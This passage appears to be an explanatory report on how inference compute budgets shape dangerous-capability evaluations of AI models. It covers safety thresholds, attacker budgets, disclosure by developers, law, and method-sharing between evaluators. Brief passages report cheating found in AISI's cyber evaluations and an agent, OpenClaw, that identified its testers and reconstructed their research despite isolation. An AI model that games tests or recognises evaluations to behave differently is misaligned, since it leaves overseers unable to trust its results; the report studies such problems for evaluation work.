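| Success rate (95% interval) | 2M tokens: 5% (1–9%)<br>10M: 18% (11–24%)<br>25M: 25% (17–32%)<br>50M: 30% (22–38%) |
| Unit | Total tokens: input, including cached text, plus output and reasoning |
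| Cap | 50M tokens per run; no turn limit; 3 minutes per tool call |
| How runs ended | Solved 30%; reached the cap 50%; gave up or repeated an answer 18%; technical fault 2% |
| Tasks and runs | 80 tasks, drawn at random from 200; 5 runs each |
| Tasks solved | 36 at least once, 30 at least twice |
| Scaffold | Simple loop with shell and Python; compaction at 130,000 tokens; high reasoning effort; model not told its budget |
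| Feedback | Whether each answer is right; nothing on partial progress |
| Submission rule | Unlimited answers; any right answer counts |
| Cost | $10 per run on average, $15 at the cap; prices of 1 October 2026, standard speed |

An evaluator who reported only one score would report that the model solved 30% of the tasks, or 5% if the test had stopped at two million tokens. Both scores are correct. The full report also shows that the last doubling of the budget added five points, so the score was still rising steeply when the test ended. Half the runs reached the cap, so a higher cap alone could raise the score to 80% at most. The model solved 36 of the 80 tasks (45%) at least once, so an attacker who can retry should expect to solve more than 30%.

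Some entries prevent misreadings even though they seem minor. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to grade some answers and left its tokens out of their counts, so they state where they used one. They also tested at most 100 tasks per benchmark, which is one reason they warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. If a report named only the benchmark, readers might compare the scores anyway.

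The report needs to give the date of its prices because they can change between the test and when someone reads about it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens from 9 November. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* gives the previous input price as $10. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The report also needs to state the speed used, because the same run in fast mode would cost double on a dollar axis and take as little as 40% of the generation time on an hours axis, while using the same number of tokens.

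Curves are harder to compare than single scores because they may cross, and because readers have to estimate values from the lines when two developers publish charts over different ranges. Developers can make comparison easier by printing the values at a few agreed budgets, as in the first row of the table. Readers who want a single number can then pick the one that fits their purpose, but they couldn't reconstruct the curve if developers published only one.

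Models are also often hard to rank, because their order can change with the budget. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes Anthropic's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Opus 5 did well with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours. A ranking at two hours alone would have been easier to read, but it would have missed the difference that matters most to somebody worried about patient attackers.

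### When the budget decides the answer

Suppose a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on this test reaches 20%. The same 400 runs support three different decisions, depending on where the evaluator sets the cap.

| Cap | Result | Against a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2M tokens | 5% (1–9%) | Clearly below |
| 10M tokens | 18% (11–24%) | Unclear |
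| 50M tokens | 30% (22–38%) | Clearly above |

The curve crosses 20% at about 13 million tokens, which cost roughly $4 at the report's prices. A developer that tested only at two million tokens would release the model without the extra safeguards, although anyone willing to spend $4 per attempt could exceed the threshold. AISI concludes from its 5% and 30% illustration that policymakers and developers need estimates of the capability ceiling, which scores at one fixed budget can't provide.

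A threshold of "20% on this test" is therefore incomplete unless the policy also fixes the compute budget and the protocol. Otherwise, whoever sets the budget decides, possibly without realizing it, whether the model passes.

The policy also needs a rule for the middle row, where the estimate is below the threshold but the interval includes it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not reached its threshold of doubling the pace of AI research. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the estimated acceleration was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. The rule "act if the best estimate reaches 2" would not require action here, but "act unless we can rule out 2" would. The data can't show which rule is right, so a developer should choose one before it sees the result.

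Most real thresholds describe a kind of harm rather than a score, and the developer weighs many tests to judge whether a model could cause that harm. This is reasonable, since no single test captures a danger well, but outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision. thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology and cyber tests for Mythos 5.2, although he agrees with the decision on biology. A capability curve can show how much of the evidence depends on the budget, but not what result would have changed the decision.

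### Whose budget counts

Choosing a compute budget partly means choosing which attacker to assume, and each row of the next table assumes a different one. The figures use the invented model's curve and a price of $0.30 per million tokens, which matches the $15 cost of a full run.

| Assumed attacker | Spending per attempt | Tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious amateur | $1 | 3.3M | About 9% |
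| Criminal working alone | $15 | 50M | 30% |
| Well-funded gang | $1,000 | 3.3B | Somewhere from 30% to 63% |
| State | $10 million | 33 trillion | At least 30% |

The first two figures come from the measured curve. For the gang, the lower figure applies if the curve flattens immediately after the cap, and the upper figure applies if it keeps rising at the same average rate. For the state, the measurements give only a lower bound.

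The amateur is below a threshold of 20% and everyone else is above it. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to measure both ends of the curve for this reason. If only a state could reach the threshold, it might be enough for a developer to monitor a few large customers, but if an amateur could, the safeguards have to work against everybody.

The second row may surprise readers because AISI's real runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. Ordinary criminals and governments can both afford the larger budget, so the gap between 5% and 30% in AISI's illustration doesn't distinguish between them.

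A rich attacker can also spread the money over many attempts. Ten million dollars would buy about 667,000 full runs of the invented model. If the model solves a task once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who makes five runs has a 99.95% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker with 667,000 independent runs would be practically certain to succeed. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances in many real settings, since the defenders of a live network would notice thousands of failed break-ins. It is more realistic when the attacker can work offline, for instance by searching a copy of a program for flaws.

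Attackers also differ in skill, and some thresholds define them by it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, is replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. These descriptions specify the attacker's knowledge but not their compute budget. Skill is probably the tighter limit for a weapon that somebody has to make in a laboratory. Omitting the budget matters more for a cyber-attack, which the agent may carry out itself.

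### Brown's case for larger tests

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has made the best-known argument for changing the thresholds themselves. He presented it at a workshop in April in *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), and gave a talk with nearly the same title at the machine learning conference ICML. In the ICML abstract, he proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute, and updating benchmarks and developers' preparedness frameworks for realistic high-compute use.

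In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Brown argues that the right way to evaluate a model is to plot its score against compute or time, and he calls safety evaluations "broken". He writes that evaluators typically run them on less than $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference. Brown doesn't specify in the slides whether the $100 covers one run or a whole test. One run is plausible, since AISI's most expensive cyber runs cost about that much or less, while a test with hundreds of runs costs thousands of dollars. If so, the state could spend 100,000 times as much on a single attempt.

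No evaluator will spend $10 million on each run, so Brown wants safety evaluations to project their results to larger budgets. The invented model's measurements span a factor of 25, from 2 to 50 million tokens, but the projection would have to reach the state's budget, which is about 667,000 times the cap. A straight line through the data would reach 100% at roughly $120,000 and predict impossible scores after that, so it can't be used to estimate the score at $10 million.

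A shorter projection is more defensible, and the evaluator can shorten it by spending much more on a few runs. Running ten hard tasks once each at $1,000 per run would cost $10,000, two and a half times as much as the original 400 runs. These ten runs would give only a rough success rate at 3.3 billion tokens, where the gang's range of 30% to 63% is now a guess, but they could show whether the curve had flattened.

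Even careful projections will sometimes be wrong because of the problems described earlier with fitting curves to low-compute runs. An overestimate can lead a developer to run an unnecessary test or delay a release, but an underestimate can lead it to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. It therefore makes sense for developers to run a larger test or strengthen safeguards in response to a high projection, but not to cancel either in response to a low one.

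A capability that costs more to use than it earns is arguably not much of a threat. A criminal won't spend $1 million in tokens on an exploit that earns $10,000. MIRI's finding that returns diminish and eventually level off in every period it examined gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker for states, which don't need an attack to make a profit.

Brown replies that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive test lets developers anticipate it and prepare. Anthropic's November price cut was 20%, so nearly all of a ten-thousandfold fall would have to come from better models and methods that need fewer or cheaper tokens. The argument doesn't depend on his exact figure. If costs fell tenfold each year, the same change would take four years, and developers would have longer to prepare.

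The objection about time is harder to answer, and Brown raises it himself. By his account, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the company's mathematics-olympiad model for hours, and current scaffolds work for days or weeks. If a future model works for months, the only way to be sure what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026, 57 and 60 days apart. A one-month run would take about half of the time between releases, and repeating it or reading the transcript would take more.

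Evaluators can shorten the wait by dividing the work among parallel agents, but Brown points out that parallel methods use compute less efficiently, so the result may understate what a patient user could get from the model. They can also start testing before the model is finished, though the version they test may differ somewhat from the one released. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that, according to thezvi, was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A third option is to release the model with strict safeguards and relax them only when the long runs have finished. This avoids delaying the release but blocks some legitimate users for a while.

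Developers have concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights. Brown still considers this enormously important, but argues that the compute needed to run a model is also becoming a strategic asset. A thief with the weights but only a few processors could reach only the lower part of the capability curve. A framework that assumes theft by a state should therefore test at the compute budget of a state with its own data centres.

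### What developers disclose

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared what seven developers had published about parallel compute in their tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | pass@30 on cyber tasks; pass@5 on a long-form virology test |
| OpenAI | pass@12 on cyber tasks; often pass@1 on self-improvement; consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology |
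| Google DeepMind, Meta | No mention |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported |

Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most open developers, used scoring rules that readers can't easily compare. A model that solves every task in 5% of runs would score 79% under Anthropic's pass@30 and 46% under OpenAI's pass@12. These labels also omit the length of each run, so thirty short attempts might have used less compute than twelve long ones.

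Consensus@32 scores the most common of 32 answers from the model. In an example from Brown's slides, this kind of voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. Voting misses a right answer that the model gives only rarely, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by testing every answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations for the setting that used parallel compute, because it considered the results for the ordinary version a strong guide. They may have been, but McFadyen and colleagues found gains of 3 to 28 points from ten parallel runs, depending on the benchmark, so the assumption is worth checking on a sample of tasks.

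Anthropic's system cards from 2026 give some budgets, but an error in one could have misled readers. In June, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Before the correction, a careful reader would have suspected that the limit lowered the score. The new wording removes that suspicion, but it doesn't show how many tokens the runs used or why they ended, since an agent with no limit may still give up after 200,000 tokens.

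Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Mythos 5 at two and six hours. Publishing both results is close to what Brown recommends.

Reports tend to state safety decisions separately from the compute budgets used in the evaluations. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and that the company sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. The summary doesn't give a compute budget for either conclusion. With a clause such as "in runs of up to 50 million tokens", policymakers, who may read only the summary, would know how large a budget the company had tested.

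In September, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to capability tests run at a single compute budget.

Since the 2025 comparison, Meta has published a 2026 safety report on its Muse Spark model, which McFadyen and colleagues cite as evidence that extra inference compute improves performance in cybersecurity. The comparison's entry for Google DeepMind covers what the company had published at the time and may not reflect its current practice.

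Anthropic's policy already contains a form of the projection that Brown wants. Its threshold for AI research applies when the company comes to "observe or expect" a specified acceleration. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met this threshold in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to the passage thezvi quotes, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A cyber threshold could use the same wording for budgets, so that a developer would have to act if it expected a model to cross the threshold with ten times as many tokens as it had used in testing.

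### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Neither threshold accounts for the inference budget. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a 2025 GovAI report, Toby Ord treats the shift to inference as a new paradigm with consequences for regulation. He also warns that developers' use of inference during training could make the most advanced systems less transparent to outsiders.

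The most specific requirements are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they should avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, using methods such as adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. Where misuse is part of the risk, the developer's elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. The Code also calls for evaluation teams to have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

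The Code therefore ties the budget to the attacker, but it doesn't set a number of tokens or dollars or require a capability curve. A test capped at $100 per run might be adequate if the developer chooses risk scenarios that include only amateurs, but it would be hard to defend if they include a state. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

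California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers choose the tests, and the law sets no inference budget. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Under either law, a developer can publish its thresholds without stating how many tokens the model could use in the tests that placed it below them.

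## How developers and government institutes share evaluation methods

The laws let a developer publish a test result without stating the inference budget used, so how well outsiders can check a result depends on how much of their work developers and evaluators choose to share. They can share six main things.

| Shared item | What the other side can check with it | Why the owner may hold it back |
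|---|---|---|
| Written method | Whether the rules suit the risk and the calculation is right | Few reasons, though short accounts omit settings |
| Software | The exact rules, by running them | The code may show how to beat the test |
| Tasks and graders | Whether the tasks are sound and right answers pass | Models may train on published tasks; some tasks would help attackers |
| Run records | Why runs ended, whether the model cheated, the score at any smaller budget | They contain solutions, exploits and sometimes private reasoning |
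| Model access | Whether the result holds in the other side's own tests | Trade secrets; the risk of theft or misuse |
| Money or tokens | Whether the curve keeps rising beyond the original cap | Cost; the tester may come to depend on the supplier |

Sharing run records probably brings the most benefit for the effort. With the logs of runs capped at 50 million tokens, an outsider can replot scores against budget up to that cap, look for a forgotten turn limit and decide how to count cheating, without new runs or access to the model. But the logs also reveal the tasks, so an evaluator who keeps the tasks private usually has to keep the logs private too.

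The advantage of private tasks is that a model can't have trained on unpublished questions. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced an evaluation programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The disadvantage is that readers have to trust NIST that the questions are good. To address this kind of problem, NIST's AI centre began working in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could eventually let an evaluator run private tasks on a developer's private model without either side revealing its material to the other.

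### Two checkpoints with one name

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview depended on access from Anthropic. McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI tested two checkpoints of the model. AISI first published results for the older checkpoint, reporting continued improvement on short hacking tasks and a significant improvement on simulated network attacks. The newer checkpoint was later the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges from start to finish. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint's runs, some with budgets of 100 million tokens, for their curves. Their paper also cites Anthropic's published account of the model.

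An outsider can check only part of this work.

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Did the protocol suit the purpose? | Mostly. The paper gives the caps, the feedback rule and the number of runs, but AISI had collected the cyber data earlier, under slightly different rules |
| What shape was the curve? | Partly. The chart is public, but the runs behind it are not |
| Were the successes honest? | No. That requires the transcripts |
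| Were the tasks sound? | No. AISI keeps them private |
| Would another evaluator get the same result? | Only with the same tasks and the same checkpoint |

Whether successes are honest matters in practice, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The result still carries more weight than a developer's own claim because AISI does not sell models.

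The two checkpoints also show that a model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested. A user of Mythos Preview can't tell from the name whether it matches the older checkpoint, the newer one or neither. Reports should therefore identify the checkpoint, at least by the date the developer supplied it.

### Repeating a protocol with Inspect

Evaluation methods are much easier to share when the tasks are public. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests for it that November. It has since added tools for isolating agents from other systems and for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published parts of the research software it uses for its own evaluations.

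Suppose an institute in another country wants to repeat AISI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, the set of 100 software repairs. It would need to:

1. Install the same version of Inspect, because default settings can change.
2. Load the same 100 tasks, with the same containers and tests.
3. Set the budget to 30 million tokens and allow 999 answers, with a summary replacing earlier turns at 130,000 tokens.
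4. Copy the reasoning limit, time limits, repetition guard and prompts.
5. Make five runs per task in each feedback condition and keep the logs.

If everything matches, the two scores should differ only by chance. The size of that difference depends on whether both institutes use the same tasks. Suppose the model solves about half the tasks and, as in the FrontierMath example, half of the variation in success lies between tasks. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two institutes that use the same tasks should get scores within about 4 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. If each draws its own 100 tasks from a larger pool, the margin is about 11 points. An eight-point gap would be a clear sign of a hidden difference if the institutes used the same tasks, but would be within the range expected from chance if they drew separate ones.

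Inspect doesn't remove every difference:

- The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since the original test.
- Effort settings don't correspond between companies. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and nobody outside the companies knows how the two compare.
- An institute may have a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, so it sees successes where another evaluator sees refusals.
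- A faster computer can finish a calculation within a three-minute limit that a slower one exceeds.
- On tests such as HealthBench, the second institute also needs the same grading model, which its developer may have retired.

Inspect also applies only the rules that somebody chose, so two institutes using it, one with its defaults and one with the settings above, would follow very different protocols.

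### AISI's partners

In their joint study, AISI and Irregular asked the same question and reached the same conclusion, but their methods differed. Each organisation used its own private tasks, and AISI capped tokens while Irregular capped turns, so their results can't be merged into one curve. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than a larger study by either organisation alone would be, because the same faulty task or badly chosen cap is unlikely to have affected both.

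On 25 May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. In June, AISI issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests for high-risk capabilities.

In July, AISI wrote that it was sharing its work on budgets with international partners to support robust evaluation and reporting, "as leading providers are now doing". It did not name the partners or the providers. The quoted phrase could mean either that the providers share their methods or that they report results at several budgets.

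Other evidence of adoption is thin. AISI itself now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how reach and reliability vary with budget. Among developers, Anthropic comes close to this practice with its results for Opus 5 at two and six hours. But Anthropic may not have taken the idea from AISI, since Noam Brown at OpenAI was also arguing for capability curves by April. The clearest sign that the sharing has worked would be a partner institute publishing a capability curve made with AISI's protocol, and none appears to have done so.

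The British and American institutes also jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results in November and December 2024. A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has worked on evaluation methods. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network has since met to discuss best practice and open questions, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

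Joint exercises are useful even when the scores are uninteresting, because institutes that get different results from the same model and tasks can trace the difference to a setting nobody had thought to write down, such as a timeout. A good exercise on compute budgets would have each institute run the same 20 tasks at 1, 10 and 50 million tokens, then compare the scores and how they change with the budget.

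### The US centre tests models but has stopped publishing the results

AISI's American counterpart is a small part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

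In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five agreements are voluntary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can test in classified environments, and developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards. Reducing safeguards matters for a capability curve because a model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero at every budget.

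The public sees little of this work. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation. Two sources told Transformer the testing continued. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By early December there was no sign that publication of the assessments had resumed.

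One result did appear through AISI, the British partner, whose website lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. The entry is undated but appears among posts from 23 July, so AISI probably published it after the halt.

The centre also still produces guidance. In October, it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions during training or evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision. Most tests at large budgets run agents this way. The practices include using single-use infrastructure, strictly limiting network access and having a way to stop an agent quickly.

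On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Uplift* is how much a model's help improves what people can do. Neither document is mainly about inference budgets, but budgets matter for uplift too. A study in which each participant may spend $10 on tokens is little evidence of how much a model would help a group that can spend $10,000. Evaluators can respond to the request for comments by asking for a rule that every uplift study state its budget.

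The White House has a separate framework for testing advanced models. On 3 August, it announced that the framework was final but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished in September. The framework may be useful to the companies and agencies that have it, but evaluators without access can't adopt its methods.

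The centre's budget also limits what it can test. Associated Press puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer, which includes a loan, estimates about $15 million for 2026 and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that, so the two accounts roughly agree. A test with 100 tasks and five runs of each would cost $7,500 at $15 per run, which the centre can easily afford. At $1,000 per run, it would cost $500,000, or 5% of the $10 million annual budget. A single attempt at $10 million, which Brown thinks a state could spend, would use the whole annual budget. A government institute of this size can run tests this expensive only if a developer supplies the compute.

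### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a place inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

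The clearest results so far are at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo Research's access at OpenAI. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, with compute for its own tests |
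| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports |
| Redactions | Limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The terms at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Those at OpenAI come from documents quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each partner gets only what its assessment needs.

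Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Because "independently evaluated" can refer to such different arrangements, a report should state who controlled publication.

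Long evaluation runs take time, and embedded evaluators could help by starting on checkpoints during training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for early access on other grounds, pointing out that a model may cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model.

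The new arrangements have so far produced little on compute budgets. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. An earlier review by METR shows how much can remain hidden even when the reviewer has good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The terms of the review let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

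METR could disclose the redactions and describe which kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that hidden evidence supports the conclusion, but they can't check how well. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also stressed that this review was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, so later reports under the new terms may show more.

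Commercial confidentiality will also conflict with reporting compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. That probably includes the amount of compute per task that a model used in training, which a forecaster needs to judge whether a performance curve will keep rising. An embedded evaluator might see the figure but be unable to publish it. The evaluator could still be allowed to publish a less precise statement, for example that the test budget was at least ten times the training range.

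Nobody has settled how to pay for these evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no compensation for its assessments but accepts access and tokens from the companies it assesses. Free tokens make long runs possible, but they also let a developer influence the largest compute budget an evaluator can test. An evaluator can reduce this influence by agreeing on the token allowance with the developer before the first run and publishing it.

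Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. It has also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. If much of Anthropic's investment pays for Accenture's work, it will be hard to call Accenture financially independent.

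Evaluators also depend on developers' employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell evaluators that a test stopped too early.

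### Common methods and shared blind spots

Anthropic has reported pass@30 scores on cyber tasks and OpenAI pass@12 scores, so their results aren't comparable. Common methods make results comparable and save work for small institutes, which can't each build a scaffold, a grader and a secure place to run agents. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

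The danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. If twenty institutes ran long tasks with Inspect's defaults, which end such runs early, all twenty might find the same false plateau, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation. Let s be the chance that a flaw in the common method hides a dangerous capability from everybody, and m the chance that an evaluator otherwise misses it through a mistake of its own. The chance that all n evaluators miss it is

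P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) · mⁿ

Suppose a single evaluator misses the capability 20% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, three evaluators all miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of that 20% comes from a shared flaw (s = 10%, m = 11%), all three miss it about 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more evaluators would barely lower that rate.

Models may also learn to recognise a common test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that recognises an evaluation might behave differently in it, which could distort the results of every institute that uses the same environment.

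A shared method can also favour whoever writes it. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a public set of evaluation tools that it developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the two companies also wrote a classification of risks that an independent leaderboard now uses to compare models. Both companies make models themselves. The classification may be good, and publishing it lets others criticise it, but a risk that the companies overlooked could now be missing from the leaderboard too.

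OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories apply their own methods. A drawback of independent methods is that evaluators may not know why their results differ. If one team reports 20% and another 35%, the difference could come from the tasks, the scaffold, the budget or the version of the model.

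The best arrangement is probably to standardise the reporting and a small part of the testing. Every evaluator would state its budgets, stopping reasons and submission rule in the same form, and would run one shared set of tasks under one protocol. For the rest of the evaluation, each would use its own private tasks and scaffold. If two evaluators agree on the shared set but not on their own tests, the difference probably lies in their methods, and they should examine the higher score first because it may reveal a capability that the other method missed. If they disagree even on the shared set, they should check whether they tested the same model under the same rules. With 20 shared tasks, five runs of each and $15 per run, the shared set would cost each evaluator $1,500.
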